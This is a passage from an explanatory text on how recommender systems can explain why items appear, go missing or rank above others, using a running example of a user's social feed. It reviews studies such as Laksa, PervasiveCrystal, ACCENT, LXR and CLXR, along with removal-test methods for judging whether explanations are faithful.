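2. **Generation.** The software compares the rules for "semi-available" with the current readings and finds the condition that failed, which is the place.
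3. **Reduction.** It removes details that she doesn't need.
4. **Presentation.** It turns what is left into a sentence, a list or a diagram.

The answer, that her place is not the library, is correct but puzzling, because she is standing in the library. She asks why her place isn't "library," and Laksa shows a map on which a circle for her estimated location overlaps the office. Now she knows that the location sensing is at fault and that rewriting her availability rules would be a mistake.

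Participants who had the right explanation of the error still judged the app differently. Three forgave it because they understood how hard it was to sense location indoors. Two judged it more harshly because they wrongly expected indoor location sensing to be as precise as GPS is outdoors. These two lacked the mental-model information they needed to judge the app fairly.

Laksa also classified sounds, using naive Bayes. For a choice between talking and music, the method starts with the odds before hearing anything and multiplies them by a ratio for each clue:

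odds of talking = starting odds × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × *r*₃ …, where *rᵢ* = P(*clueᵢ* | talking) / P(*clueᵢ* | music)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that talking and music start out equally likely. The changes in pitch are three times as likely with talking, the lack of pauses is four times as likely with music, and the volume is twice as likely with music. The odds of talking are then 3 × ¼ × ½ = 3/8, so the chance of music is 8/11, or about 73%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the app can draw each clue as a bar that points toward talking or music and whose length shows the clue's weight.

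This display gives the classifier's real reasons, but those reasons can still lead to a wrong answer. In one scenario, a friend was talking in a meeting, but Laksa classified the sound as music with 93% certainty. A participant accepted the classification because the figure was above 90%, and was confused to learn that it was wrong.

A similar chart could show how much likes and replies each added to a post's score on X, since that score is also a sum. But the chart wouldn't explain why the network expected Ruth to reply, and none of the toolkit's four kinds of model is a neural network.

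Answering on demand also requires records. Ruth may ask about the axe video an hour later, when her feed has changed and recalculating would give a different result. If each of Meta's 100 or more models scored each of about 500 posts, they would produce some 50,000 predictions every time she opened Facebook. Keeping only the main reasons for the posts she saw would take far less storage, but the system would then have no record to explain why she didn't see Daniel's photos.

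### A little at a time

Lim and Dey tried to keep Laksa's explanations simple by, for instance, renaming "spectral entropy" as "pitch pureness" and replacing numbers with diagrams. The 12 people who completed the study still found the explanations too much. An explanation of someone's availability could contain up to nine reasons, while one participant suggested a limit of three or four. Another grew tired of asking and felt she was learning less and less about what her friend was doing.

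Choosing a question was also difficult. Some people who wanted to know why they weren't semi-available asked when they would be semi-available, then compared the conditions with the current readings themselves. The why-not explanation would have shown them the relevant condition. In the library scenario, one participant saw "library" among the conditions and thought it meant that the app had located her correctly. Another disliked the why-not explanations for their "excessive use of negatives," which had also caused trouble in the 2009 experiments.

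Lim and Dey therefore recommend giving a short answer first, with more detail on request, and offering only one to three types of question at a time. Users would start with what the system concluded and how certain it is. They could then ask why, look at the inputs or see the alternatives, and only after that ask why an alternative was not chosen. Ruth's phone might first show "suggested for you." Tapping that would show "you watched three woodworking videos this week," and a further tap would list the videos and let her ask about another post.

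They designed this sequence to address the problems people had with Laksa, and didn't test it. But Hernandez Bocanegra's later experiments with the hotel recommender support the general idea, suggesting that extra detail helps when people have asked for it. In an experiment with 152 people, long fixed explanations got no better ratings than short ones. In another, with 170 people, explanations got better ratings when people had more options to open further detail themselves.

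### Menus that write themselves

Laksa's menu offered the same few types of question for everything. A menu can instead list questions about particular events, which people may find easier to recognize. *PervasiveCrystal* (Vermeulen, Vanderhulst and colleagues, 2010) presented software that generates such a menu automatically for rooms full of sensors and screens.

Their example is a museum visitor who waves at a screen. A film starts, and then the lights go out. On a handheld device, the visitor opens a menu that lists recent events as questions, newest first, and picks "Why did the lights go out?" The software finds the rule that turned them off and the event that triggered the rule, then finds the cause of that event in the same way. The lights went out because the film started, and the film started because a camera sensed motion.

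PervasiveCrystal builds its menu of why-not questions from rules that didn't run, since a list of events can't include one that never happened. It turns the results those rules would have had into questions. A rule doesn't run if nothing triggers it, or if something triggers it but its condition is false. When the visitor waves again and nothing happens, the answer to "Why didn't the movie play?" is that the camera sensed no motion. The visitor then notices that the camera's cable is unplugged.

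Each answer comes with controls that let the visitor reverse an unwanted action, trigger one that didn't happen or open a panel with finer settings.

All five people who tried an early version found the causes of the events they had to explain, and three used the controls without help. The main problem was a menu that filled up when many events happened quickly, such as when someone kept setting off the motion sensor. Vermeulen and colleagues suggest grouping repeated events into one question. They also warn that the number of possibilities to check for why-not questions grows exponentially as the environment becomes more complex.

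This kind of menu would be too long to use on a feed, because Ruth's feed left out nearly every post on Facebook. She would first have to narrow the list, perhaps by entering Daniel's name and choosing from his recent posts. PervasiveCrystal also works only with rules, so it could explain that a post was missing because of a muted word, but not because of a low score from a neural network.

### Asking in one's own words

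With a chatbot, Ruth could type her question. In *Conversational review-based explanations for recommender systems*, Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler (2021) studied what people would ask one. They gave 20 people a list of six recommended hotels and a chat box, and told them to ask about the reasons for the recommendations. A researcher secretly wrote the replies, following a script.

The participants asked 81 questions. The most common kind, with 29, asked for a fact about one hotel, such as whether it had a pool. Another 14 asked why the system had recommended a particular hotel. Almost nobody asked about the recommender itself, for example how it worked or what data it used. Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler suggest this was because the recommendations contained nothing strange enough to arouse suspicion and because choosing a hotel is a low-risk decision.

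The same may be true of most posts on a feed, but the interviews about tracking showed that Facebook users have been more suspicious. The chat box also worked well for people who wanted to know about hotels, and the answers to their questions were in the reviews. But the answer to "Where are Daniel's photos?" is in the platform's records.

Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler then built an automatic version. They collected 1,806 questions about hotels and used them to train software to recognize what a person is asking. The system answered in more than 80% of cases and asked people to rephrase or add something in about 7%. People mostly found the answers helpful.

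Their final experiment, published in *Explaining Recommendations through Conversations* (Hernandez-Bocanegra and Ziegler, 2023), compared this chatbot with a version in which people clicked links and buttons. Hernandez Bocanegra reports that the 162 participants rated the two about equally overall, though ratings depended partly on their familiarity with charts. With either version, people gave better ratings when they could explore the explanations in more depth.

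These ratings covered explanation quality, transparency and trust, but not what people had learned. The explanations also mainly described the hotels, not how the system behaved, and gave figures such as the percentage of guests who praised the food.

### Automatic, button, menu or conversation

| Method | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic explanation | Reaches people who wouldn't think to ask | Takes up space, and the designer has to guess the foil |
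| Button on a post | Stays out of the way until someone wants it | Can't appear on a missing post |
| Menu of questions | Shows people what they can ask | Grows too long, and people may pick the wrong question |
| Conversation | Lets people name any foil | People have to know what to ask, and the software may misunderstand |

No experiment here compared all four. The hotel results suggest that being able to ask for more information matters more than whether people click or type to do it. A feed could sensibly combine the four. An unexpected post from a stranger could carry a short automatic label, with a button that opens two or three likely questions. To ask about a missing post, Ruth would need a search box or a chat that she could open from anywhere in the app.

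Large language models make the chat far easier to build. The hotel chatbot needed specially trained software to sort questions into types, but a current language model can work out what Ruth means by "where are the baby pics Dan told me about?" It can also replace the chatbot's fixed templates with generated text. Hernandez Bocanegra thought people might find the templates repetitive, but also pointed out that generated text must still reflect how the recommender reached its result. A language model without access to the ranking records can only give Ruth a plausible guess.

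In a safer design, the language model would turn Ruth's message into a structured request containing a type of question, a person and a post. The platform's own software would check whether she is allowed to see the post and look up what happened to it. The language model would then put the result into plain English without adding other reasons. The right answer would be "we don't know" if the platform had kept no record of why the post was missing.

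## How can a recommender work out why it showed an item?

An explanation can match a user's history without giving the real reason an item was shown. Suppose Facebook has kept every record it needs, and Ruth asks why the axe video is in her feed. A program could compare the video with her user log and answer, "because you watched a woodworking clip." Ruth would probably accept that, but the program can find the match without any information about how the recommender used her history. The clip might have made no difference, and the model might have chosen the video because Ruth often argues in the comments under strangers' videos and it predicted she would reply.

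### The removal test

A platform can test whether an explanation is faithful by removing the cited actions from the user's profile, running the recommender again and checking whether it still shows the item. If the axe video still appears without the woodworking clip, the clip wasn't the reason it was shown.

In a toy example, Ruth's profile contains three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*, which add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to the score of item T. T needs a score of at least 0.5 to appear.

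| Actions removed | T's score | Does T appear? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | Yes |
| *c* | 0.8 | Yes |
| *b* | 0.6 | Yes |
| *b* and *c* | 0.5 | Yes |
| *a* | 0.4 | No |

If only one action can be removed, removing *a* is the only way to hide T. The explanation "You're seeing this because of *b*" therefore fails the test, even though *b* raised the score.

The explanation depends on the threshold as well as the contributions. If T needed a score of only 0.3, no single removal would hide it, because it would still score 0.4 without *a*. The smallest set whose removal would hide T would be *a* and *b*. If T needed 0.55, two separate explanations would work, because removing either *a* alone or *b* and *c* together would hide T.

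An explanation that fails the removal test can still be true in another sense. *GREASE* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a method for explaining recommenders, distinguishes actions that are sufficient for a recommendation from actions that are necessary for it. The removal test checks only whether the cited actions were necessary. When T needs only 0.3, *b* is sufficient, because it could get T into the feed on its own, but it isn't necessary. "Because you watched this" could mean that the action was sufficient or that it was necessary, and people who plan to change their behavior need to know which.

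There are two ways to rerun the recommender. The quick way is to delete the actions from the model's input without retraining it. The thorough way is to also delete them from the training data and retrain the model, since it may have learned from them. On a feed, the rerun should also repeat the step that picks candidates, and use the posts and likes that existed when Ruth opened the app.

Yao, Wang and Li (2022) of ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, used the thorough version to score explanations in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*. After retraining, they subtracted the recommended film's score from that of the highest-scoring other film, so a positive result means the recommended film has lost first place.

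An online survey of 400 people then tested whether this score matched human judgment. Participants imagined they had watched nine popular films, saw a recommended film with three of the nine given as the explanation, and rated the explanation from 1 to 5. Explanations with high removal scores averaged 4.12 for helping people understand why the system had recommended the film, compared with 3.57 for those with low scores.

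But when people rated how well an explanation showed how the system works, their ratings correlated more closely with shared genres than with the removal score. "The genres are matched. I can understand it," one wrote. The recommender had learned only from item ratings and had no information about genres. The survey covered only twelve explanations, too few to establish that people generally prefer faithful ones, but the comments show that people can easily mistake a plausible reason for the real one.

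### Finding a path from the user to the post

Running the removal test takes access to the recommender, which users and most researchers don't have. Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and Weikum (2019) therefore tried something else in *FAIRY*, which was to connect people's actions to the items in their feeds using only information those people could see. Their program works in three steps:

1. It builds a graph of the people, topics and posts around the user. The links are actions, such as following someone or upvoting a post, and each action has a date.
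2. It finds every chain of links that leads from the user to the puzzling item, and discards any chain that includes an action from after the user saw the item.
3. It ranks the remaining paths by how relevant or surprising people are likely to find them, using simple clues such as a path's length, the number of followers its people have and how specific its topics are.

In the paper's example, Alice is puzzled by a post about making bombs. One path connects her to the post through her friend Bob, who is friends with Charlie, who follows Chemistry, the post's topic. Another path goes through a question she once asked about food. The site files food under Organics, and the post's author filed the post there too.

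Ghazimatin and colleagues hired 20 people to use Quora, a question-and-answer site, and 20 to use Last.fm. Each opened a new account and spent 20 hours on the site in one-hour sessions. Over two months, the participants reported 2,410 items with no obvious connection to them. After each session, the researchers picked three such items per person. Participants then compared pairs of paths to the same item and chose the more relevant path and the more surprising one.

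FAIRY correctly predicted which of two paths was more relevant 60% of the time on Quora and 56% on Last.fm. It predicted which was more surprising 60% of the time on Quora and 54% on Last.fm. Guessing would score 50%, and none of three older methods scored above 52%. Models trained on one person's choices did better for most participants, so people seem to differ in what they find relevant.

Those gains are small, and even a perfect score would show only which connections people prefer. Quora items had an average of 28,527 paths each, even though the researchers limited paths to four steps. With that many to choose from, FAIRY could probably find a plausible path to a post that Quora had picked at random. Discarding actions that came too late rules out some causes, but it can't identify the real one. The researchers acknowledge this, describing the paths as a substitute that users could find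 plausible when the true reason isn't available. A path might remind Alice of a question she had forgotten asking, but it is a poor basis for deciding what to stop doing.

### Estimating the effect of each action

A platform can use its model to look for causes, but it can't test the removal of every possible set of a user's actions. Three actions form seven sets, and 100 actions form more than 10³⁰. Retraining a neural network even once for each question would be slow.

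Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders*, get around this with a method called ACCENT. It uses influence functions, a statistical technique for estimating how a trained model would change if one piece of its training data were missing. For each past action, ACCENT estimates how far the recommended item's score would fall without it. It does the same for a rival item that the recommender ranked lower, then subtracts:

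influence on the gap = fall in T's score − fall in the rival's score

ACCENT sorts the actions by this figure and adds them to the explanation one at a time until their total influence exceeds T's lead over the rival. It repeats this with each of the other top recommendations as the rival and reports the smallest set it finds. In the paper's example, a user would have got *Apt Pupil* instead of *The Godfather II* if they hadn't watched *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather*.

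In the toy case, the reason for showing T depends on which item it is compared with. Suppose a rival item, R, scores 0.7, of which 0.5 comes from action *a* and none from *b* or *c*. Removing *a* lowers both scores by 0.5, so T still ranks higher. Removing *b* lowers only T's score, from 0.9 to 0.6, which puts R ahead. So although *a* contributes most to T's score, *b* is the reason T ranks above R. Lipton's difference condition gives the same result, because a cause that both items share can't explain why one ranks higher.

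With one of the two recommenders tested, taking the rival into account also shortened the explanations. ACCENT's listed fewer than five films on average, compared with about nine for explanations that ranked actions only by their effect on the recommended film.

Tran and colleagues tested the explanations for 452 people in a set of film ratings by retraining the recommender without the films each explanation cited. The film predicted to replace the original recommendation ranked first 57% of the time with one recommender and 82% with the other. The test was strict, since an explanation failed if a third film ranked first. Even so, a platform that used ACCENT with the first recommender would wrongly tell users "you would have got this instead" more than four times in ten.

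ACCENT's errors came from its shortcuts. It assumes that removing an action changes only a few of the model's parameters, and it adds up the effects of actions as though they were independent. It sometimes overestimates the total effect and stops adding actions too early. Tran and colleagues suggest retraining the model once at the end to check the answer, and adding more actions if the answer fails.

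### Training a second model to mark what mattered

ACCENT has to do a new search for every question. *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Barkan, Bogina and colleagues, 2024) introduces LXR (Learning to eXplain Recommendations), which does most of the computation in advance by training a second neural network on many users' profiles. Given one person's profile and a recommended item, this explainer network scores each entry in the profile from 0 to 1 for how much it mattered. The set of scores is called a mask.

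Nobody has a collection of correct masks to train on, so the explainer learns from how the recommender responds. Varasteh and colleagues, who adapted LXR to explain why one item ranks above another, describe three goals of this kind of training:

- If the recommender gets only the marked entries, the item's score should stay high.
- If it gets everything except the marked entries, the score should fall.
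- The mask should mark as little as possible.

In the toy case with a threshold of 0.5, a mask that marks only *a* meets all three goals. T appears with *a* alone, scoring 0.5, and disappears without *a*, scoring 0.4. The first two goals correspond to sufficiency and necessity. The recommender stays frozen during training, because otherwise the explainer could improve its results by changing the system it should explain.

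A mask is only a prediction about what matters. To turn it into an explanation that passes the removal test, the platform removes the highest-scoring entry, runs the recommender again, and continues down the list until the item drops out. This takes a handful of quick runs instead of a search through every combination. LXR works with any recommender whose output changes smoothly enough for the training software to calculate how small changes in the input affect it. This includes most neural networks.

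### Why explanations that pass get long

The examples so far involve one or two actions, but real cases usually involve more. *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues, November 2026) compared seven methods on MovieLens-1M, a standard collection of film ratings. It counted how many films each method had to remove from a person's history to push the top recommendation out of the top five, and treated any attempt that needed more than 50 removals as a failure.

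| Method | Average films removed | Attempts that succeeded | Successes with fewer than three films |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCENT | 10.4 | 99% | 7% |
| SPINRec | 12.3 | 100% | 5% |
| LXR | 15.9 | 93% | 0% |
| SHAP | 20.8 | 76% | 1% |

SHAP is a general technique for dividing a prediction among a model's inputs. SPINRec comes from *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025), which argues that researchers have paid too little attention to whether explanations of recommendations match the model. The three methods left out of the table needed between 16 and 19 removals on average.

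Even without the low ratings, this collection has about 95 films per person, and many of them can support the same recommendation. Removing one war film does little if twenty others remain. Similarly, in the toy case with the low threshold, T had more support than it needed, so no single action was necessary. A feed that draws on thousands of likes and views could well have the same problem, though these experiments didn't include one.

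A better search wouldn't help much. In *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations*, Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke (2026) tried every combination for MovieLens users whose LXR explanations contained at most 20 films. The smallest sets that moved a film down ten places averaged 7 films, compared with 8 to 10 for their improved version of LXR. They doubt that users could easily follow an explanation with more than five films.

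A method can also produce short explanations that are wrong, so an explanation's length means little without its success rate. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested ACCENT and LXR on MovieLens-1M with a different recommender. ACCENT cited one film on average, but removing it pushed the recommendation out of the top five only 15% of the time. LXR cited about 11 films, and removing them had that effect 76% of the time. ACCENT did much better in Cahlik and colleagues' results, probably because they kept removing films until the recommendation left the top five, whereas ACCENT normally stops once it predicts that another film will overtake the recommended one.

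An item can also have more than one explanation that passes. Varasteh and colleagues compared LXR's sets with those from a simpler method based on similarity and found little overlap, with scores between 0.16 and 0.36 on a scale where 1 means identical lists. As in the toy case with the 0.55 threshold, quite different sets of actions can each be a true answer. A platform could reasonably show the set that the user would find easiest to recognize or change.

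For some items, no set works. A very popular film, for example, may stay near the top whatever the recommender knows about the person. Varasteh and colleagues suggest explaining such films by what users in general watch. Similarly, if Ruth got the axe video mainly because so many people were sharing it, her profile would not show the main cause.

### Letting a language model shorten the list

Cahlik and colleagues tried to solve the length problem by having a large language model summarize the removed films. They gave the model a random sample of up to 20 removed films and up to 20 others from the person's history. They included only each film's release year and genres, leaving out the titles so that the model couldn't use information about the films from its training. The model then completed the phrase "because you watched," for example with "mystery and action films from 1970s to 1990s."

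The researchers scored each summary in two ways. Correctness is the share of the removed films that fit the description. Informativeness is correctness minus the share of the *other* films that fit:

informativeness = share of removed films that fit − share of remaining films that fit

Informativeness runs from −1 to 1. If a description fits 10 of 20 removed films and 7 of 20 others, its correctness is 0.50 and its informativeness is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15. The subtraction is needed because a description such as "films" would be correct for everything on the list but useless. A score of 0 means that the description fits the films that mattered no better than the ones that didn't.

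Three small language models generated the summaries, each with and without extra training to prefer better ones. Average correctness was at most 0.52 and average informativeness at most 0.22 for any combination. The typical summary therefore missed about half of the films it was supposed to describe, and described them only slightly better than it described the rest of the person's history.

The summaries were much better written than they were informative. In most combinations, a separate program trained on human judgments rated the language of more than 70% of them acceptable. One that passed, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s," had an informativeness of −0.20, meaning it fitted the films that didn't matter better than the ones that did. Another summary, "drama films from 1960s to 1990s," had an informativeness of 0.40 but failed the language check. A reader who sees only the wording can't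 tell which of the two is more accurate.

Suppose that hiding the axe video means removing twelve of Ruth's actions, eight of them DIY videos she watched and four of them arguments in the comments under strangers' posts. "Because you watch DIY videos" fits eight of the twelve. If a quarter of her other activity also involves DIY videos, this summary scores 0.67 for correctness and 0.42 for informativeness, well above the best averages in the study. But it leaves out the arguments, which may be what she would most like to know about. It could also mislead her into removing only the eight DIY videos, which wouldn't hide the axe video if no set smaller than the twelve would work.

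A summary also gives a different kind of reason than the list does. The recommender in this experiment learned from which films people had watched, not from genres or release years. The language model looked for a pattern in the genres and release years, which came from the researchers' labels. Unlike the films on the list, that pattern did not have to pass the removal test. Participants in Yao and colleagues' survey found reasons based on genre transparent, so users may well trust these summaries more than the lists behind them.

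An informativeness of 0.22 at best is too low to support Cahlik and colleagues' conclusion that summaries can make these explanations more accessible "without losing their causal grounding." Better models and richer descriptions than year and genre might raise the score, and a rough summary may still be more useful than a list of sixteen films if people won't read the list. Varasteh and colleagues suggest letting people open the full list behind a summary, which would allow Ruth to find the arguments. A platform could also test the summary by removing everything that fits the description and running the recommender again. Neither of the study's two content scores includes that step.

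## How can a recommender work out why an item is missing or ranked lower?

The removal test works only for items that the recommender showed. If Daniel's photos aren't in Ruth's feed, there is nothing to push out, so the platform has to work out what would have brought the photos in.

That is harder, partly because nobody can prepare explanations for everything a feed leaves out, so Ruth has to name the post she means.

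The cause may also have nothing to do with what Ruth did. The item may not be in the catalogue, it may have just missed a cutoff, other users may not have rated it, or a rule may have removed it. Searching her profile would not find any of these causes.

### Checking the causes in order

Software can check such causes one at a time if the recommender is simple enough. *Why-Not Questions & Explanations for Collaborative Filtering* (Stratigi, Tzompanaki and Stefanidis) presents a procedure for doing this in a recommender that predicts a person's ratings from those of users with similar tastes (peers).

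In their version, two people are peers if their past ratings correlate at 0.8 or more, where 1 is perfect agreement. The recommender uses only the 100 most similar peers. It predicts a rating for each film by combining these peers' ratings, giving more weight to the more similar peers. It skips any film that fewer than three peers have rated, because one or two ratings are weak evidence. It then recommends the ten films with the highest predicted ratings.

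When someone asks why a film is missing, the program goes through these checks:

1. **Is the film in the catalogue?** If not, that is the answer.
2. **Does its prediction equal that of a film on the list?** If so, it lost a tie, perhaps only because the other film came first in the database.
3. **Is it in the top 20?** If so, the list was too short.
4. **Has anyone rated it?** If not, the recommender has nothing to go on.
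5. **Have any peers rated it?** If so, the program lists their ratings and how similar each peer is to the user, and notes whether too few peers, or too few of the closest ones, have rated the film. If not, it lists the other users who have.

Stratigi and colleagues stop the third check at 20, twice the list's length. Without a limit, "the list was too short" would be true of every film with a prediction, since a long enough list would include them all, and it could hide more useful explanations. On a feed, "you stopped scrolling too soon" would be an equally unhelpful explanation for a post in 400th place.

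The fifth check separates cases that look the same to the user. Suppose two films are missing from Ruth's list. Five peers rated the first, all with one or two stars. Only two peers rated the second, both with five stars. The explanation "People like you don't enjoy this" is true of the first film but false of the second, which is missing because it has fewer than the required three peer ratings.

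An engineer could respond by lowering the minimum, which Ruth can't do. The procedure is for engineers, and its raw output includes other people's identities and ratings, which a site couldn't show to the public. The paper suggests using the procedure to find out why a particular company's products are never recommended to a user.

The paper leaves ordinary users to future work, but mentions a woman who wonders why a career site never suggests managerial jobs to her. The answer "None of your peers has rated these jobs" could be correct and still miss the problem. Her peers might mostly be women too, and the site might never have shown them those jobs either.

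### What kept films off the list

Stratigi and colleagues ran the procedure on MovieLens 20M, a public set of ratings for 27,278 films. They used 100 moderately active users, who had rated about 50 films each, and 100 active users, who had rated about 150. They asked about four sets of 100 films, which ranged from about 2,000 ratings per film to about 8,000.

The type of answer depended heavily on the film's popularity. For moderately active users and the least popular films, in more than half of cases no peer had rated the film, and peers' opinions explained fewer than 20%. For the most popular films, peers' opinions explained more than 95%. So a fairly obscure film is usually missing because the recommender has too little evidence, rather than because it predicts the user would dislike the film.

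The researchers also calculated how far an engineer would have to lower the similarity cutoff of 0.8 for the recommender to make a prediction in the cases where no peer had rated the film. The average reduction needed was less than 0.04.

Lowering the cutoff would only give the film a predicted rating, and if that rating were one star, the film would still be missing. It could also change who counts as a peer for everyone else, which could change their recommendations.

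A feed could use a similar series of checks, starting with whether the post exists and whether Ruth is allowed to see it. But it shouldn't stop at the first cause, since unmuting a word may not be enough to bring a post back. The platform could put the post back, run the next step and continue until the post reached the feed or there were no steps left. The answer might be, "You muted a word in this post. Without that, it would have been about 300th." This takes more computation, but Ruth learns whether unmuting the word is worth the trouble.

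### Finding actions that would bring an item back

Knowing why an item is missing doesn't always tell a user how to get it recommended. *Why-Not Explainable Graph Recommender* (Attolou, Tzompanaki and colleagues, 2024) presents EMiGRe, a system that looks for a set of the user's own actions to add or remove so that the missing item becomes the top recommendation.

This method works with a recommender that stores its data as a graph, in which an action such as rating a film is a link between a user and an item. The explanation is a set of links that start at the user. This rules out answers such as "other people would have to like this," which the user couldn't act on.

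*EMiGRe* (Attolou and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates an interface for asking why an item is missing. The user finds the missing item (the foil) in the graph, chooses whether to look for actions to add or to remove, and gets the answer as text or as a diagram.

The toy example from the previous section shows how adding actions differs from removing them. An item needs a score of 0.5 to appear. Item T scores 0.9, with 0.5 from action *a*, 0.3 from *b* and 0.1 from *c*. Suppose a missing item, M, scores 0.3, none of it from these three actions.

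- **Adding:** One new action worth 0.7 to M raises it to 1.0, which puts it above T.
- **Removing:** Without *a* and *b*, T falls to 0.1 and M is ahead with 0.3.

Removing actions moves M to first place, but M still doesn't get into the feed because its score is below 0.5. In this toy case, removing actions can only lower the scores of M's rivals.

In some real graph recommenders, deleting one of a user's links can raise an item's score. Many of these recommenders simulate a walker who starts at the user and follows links at random, and they give high scores to items the walker reaches often. If Ruth has four links, the walker takes each one a quarter of the time. With one link deleted, it takes each of the other three a third of the time, so items it reaches through them can score higher.

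Adding actions is complicated because a new action can also raise the scores of other items. If the action that adds 0.7 to M's score also added 0.2 to T's, T would score 1.1 and stay first. An action is likely to raise both scores when the items are similar, since evidence that Ruth would like one is also evidence that she would like the other.

Most people also don't need an item to rank first. Ruth wants to see Daniel's photos somewhere in her feed, not necessarily at the top, and M needs only 0.2 more to appear. An explanation of how to get M into first place could lead her to do much more than necessary.

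A recommender also has far more actions to consider adding than removing. A person with 100 past actions has 4,950 pairs that could be removed, while a site with the 27,278 films of MovieLens 20M has about 372 million pairs that could be added. Many different additions might work, and the smallest may be a strange one. For example, Ruth might learn that liking one post about prams would bring up Daniel's photos, even though she has no interest in prams.

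Attolou and colleagues concluded from an experiment on a real-world data set that computing these explanations is feasible. Suggesting an action the user could add answers "how to" more directly than "why not." It would be odd to tell Ruth that the photos are missing because she never liked a post about prams, even if liking one would have made them appear, since thousands of other actions she didn't take would have worked equally well.

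### When a whole group is missing

Someone who asks "why are there no comedies?" isn't asking about any particular film. *Counterfactual Explanations for Recommendations Bias* handles such questions by comparing averages:

preference ratio = average predicted rating for the group / average predicted rating for everything else

If a recommender predicts an average of 2.8 stars for comedies and 3.5 for other films, the ratio is 0.8. The paper usually counts a ratio below 1 as bias against the group and looks for changes to the user's own ratings that would raise it. The explanation might be that the ratio is low mainly because the user once gave three comedies one star each.

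"Bias" is a strong word for this, since someone who dislikes comedies ought to have a ratio below 1. The measure also covers films that would never reach the list, so changing the user's ratings might lift hundreds of comedies from 2.8 to 3.1 stars without putting one in the top ten. But the measure could help show that low ratings from one bad week of comedies are still lowering the predictions for all of them.

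### Why one item ranks above another

If both items are on the list, the question is easier because the recommender has scored both.

We can add an item C to the toy case. Like the rival R in the previous section, C scores 0.7, with 0.5 from *a* and nothing from *b*, but the remaining 0.2 comes from *c*.

| Action removed | T's score | C's score | Which is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.7 | T |
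| *a* | 0.4 | 0.2 | T |
| *b* | 0.6 | 0.7 | C |
| *c* | 0.8 | 0.5 | T |

As before, *a* is the reason T appears, and *b* is the reason it ranks higher. Action *c* favors C, so removing it widens T's lead. A platform that used one stored explanation for both questions would answer one of them incorrectly.

Varasteh and colleagues developed CLXR to find actions like *b*. It extends LXR, the method that trains a second network to mark the profile entries that matter for a recommendation. The simplest version makes a separate mask for each item and multiplies:

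mark for the comparison = mark for T × (1 − mark for C)

An entry gets a high comparison mark only if it matters for T and doesn't matter for C. Suppose LXR gives *a*, *b* and *c* marks of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for T, and 1, 0 and 0.4 for C. The comparison marks are then 0, 0.6 and 0.12, so *b* correctly comes first. The small positive mark for *c* is a flaw, because removing *c* would make it harder for C to overtake T.

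The best version, CLXR-joint, keeps the multiplication but trains the network for comparisons from the start. Training minimizes a total penalty, or loss:

loss = λ₁ × comparison + λ₂ × support + λ₃ × removal + λ₄ × size

The λs set how much each term counts. In the formulas below, T(…) and C(…) are the scores the recommender gives the two items when its input is only the entries in brackets.

| Term | Formula | What makes it small |
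|---|---|---|
| Comparison | −log(T(comparison marks) − C(comparison marks)) | The marked entries alone put T far ahead of C |
| Support | −log T(T's own marks) | The entries marked for T give it a high score |
| Removal | log T(all but T's marks) + log T(all but comparison marks) | T scores low without the marked entries |
| Size | Sum of the comparison marks | The mask marks very little |

In the toy case, marking only *b* gives T 0.3 and C 0, so the comparison term is −log 0.3, or about 1.20. Marking all three actions reduces the gap between T and C to 0.2, which gives a worse comparison term of about 1.61. Marking *a* and *b* also gives about 1.20, but the size term makes it worse than marking *b* alone.

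The explanation is meant to show that C would overtake T if the marked entries were removed, but none of the terms directly rewards that outcome. The removal term pushes T's score down regardless of C's. So CLXR's masks, like LXR's, still need the removal test.

### How often CLXR finds a reversal

Varasteh and colleagues ran that test. For each user, they took the top recommendation as T and a random item from second to tenth place as C. They removed the 10% of the profile with the highest marks and ran the recommender again, then repeated this with 20%, 30% and so on until C scored higher than T.

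This gives two measures. Coverage is the share of users for whom some removal on this path reverses the order. The smallest reversing removal is the average number of entries the program had removed when the order first reversed, counting only the users for whom it did.

The table gives results on MovieLens-1M for two recommenders. One is a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a person's history into a short list of numbers and uses them to predict the person's tastes. The other uses matrix factorization, which represents each user and film as a set of learned numbers.

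| Method | Autoencoder: coverage | Autoencoder: films removed | Factorization: coverage | Factorization: films removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLXR-joint | 92% | 21 | 80% | 24 |
| LXR | 82% | 30 | 72% | 33 |
| ACCENT | 77% | 34 | 68% | 28 |
| Most popular films first | 74% | 64 | 56% | 50 |

Training for comparisons clearly helps, but 21 films is still more than a fifth of the average profile in this collection.

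Removing films in steps of 10% makes the explanations look longer than they need to be. Each step takes nine or ten films from an average profile, so an order that one film could reverse would still count as needing nine or ten. The coverage figure is too generous because it has no limit on how many films can be removed. It includes reversals that happen only after deleting nearly everything the person watched, which explain almost nothing about their tastes.

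Data from Pinterest, a site where people save images, was the closest thing to a feed in these experiments. CLXR-joint covered 77% of users with matrix factorization, removing 9 items on average, and 78% with the autoencoder, removing 12. People in this data had only about 25 items each, so those explanations would list between a third and a half of a typical profile. ACCENT did better than CLXR-joint with the autoencoder, covering 86% of users with 9 removals.

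Some individual explanations are short. In the paper's example, which uses an invented profile, *Alien* ranks above *Braveheart* because of *Halloween*, *Forbidden Planet* and *Brazil*. The profile also contains *Apollo 13*, *Mission to Mars* and *War of the Worlds*, but these scored much lower. "Because you like science fiction" would therefore sound plausible but poorly describe what affected the ranking.

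### Popular items

Sometimes no realistic change to a user's profile can reverse the order of two items. The paper compares *Barbie* with *A Taste of Cherry*, an Iranian film that won the top prize at Cannes in 1997. A recommender trained on general American audiences is unlikely to rank *A Taste of Cherry* above *Barbie*, whatever a user has watched.

Popular items also make poor explanations. Removing *Titanic* and *Star Wars* from someone's history may well reorder their recommendations, but "if you hadn't watched *Titanic*" could apply to half the items on the list, so it would do little to explain why one particular item ranks below another.

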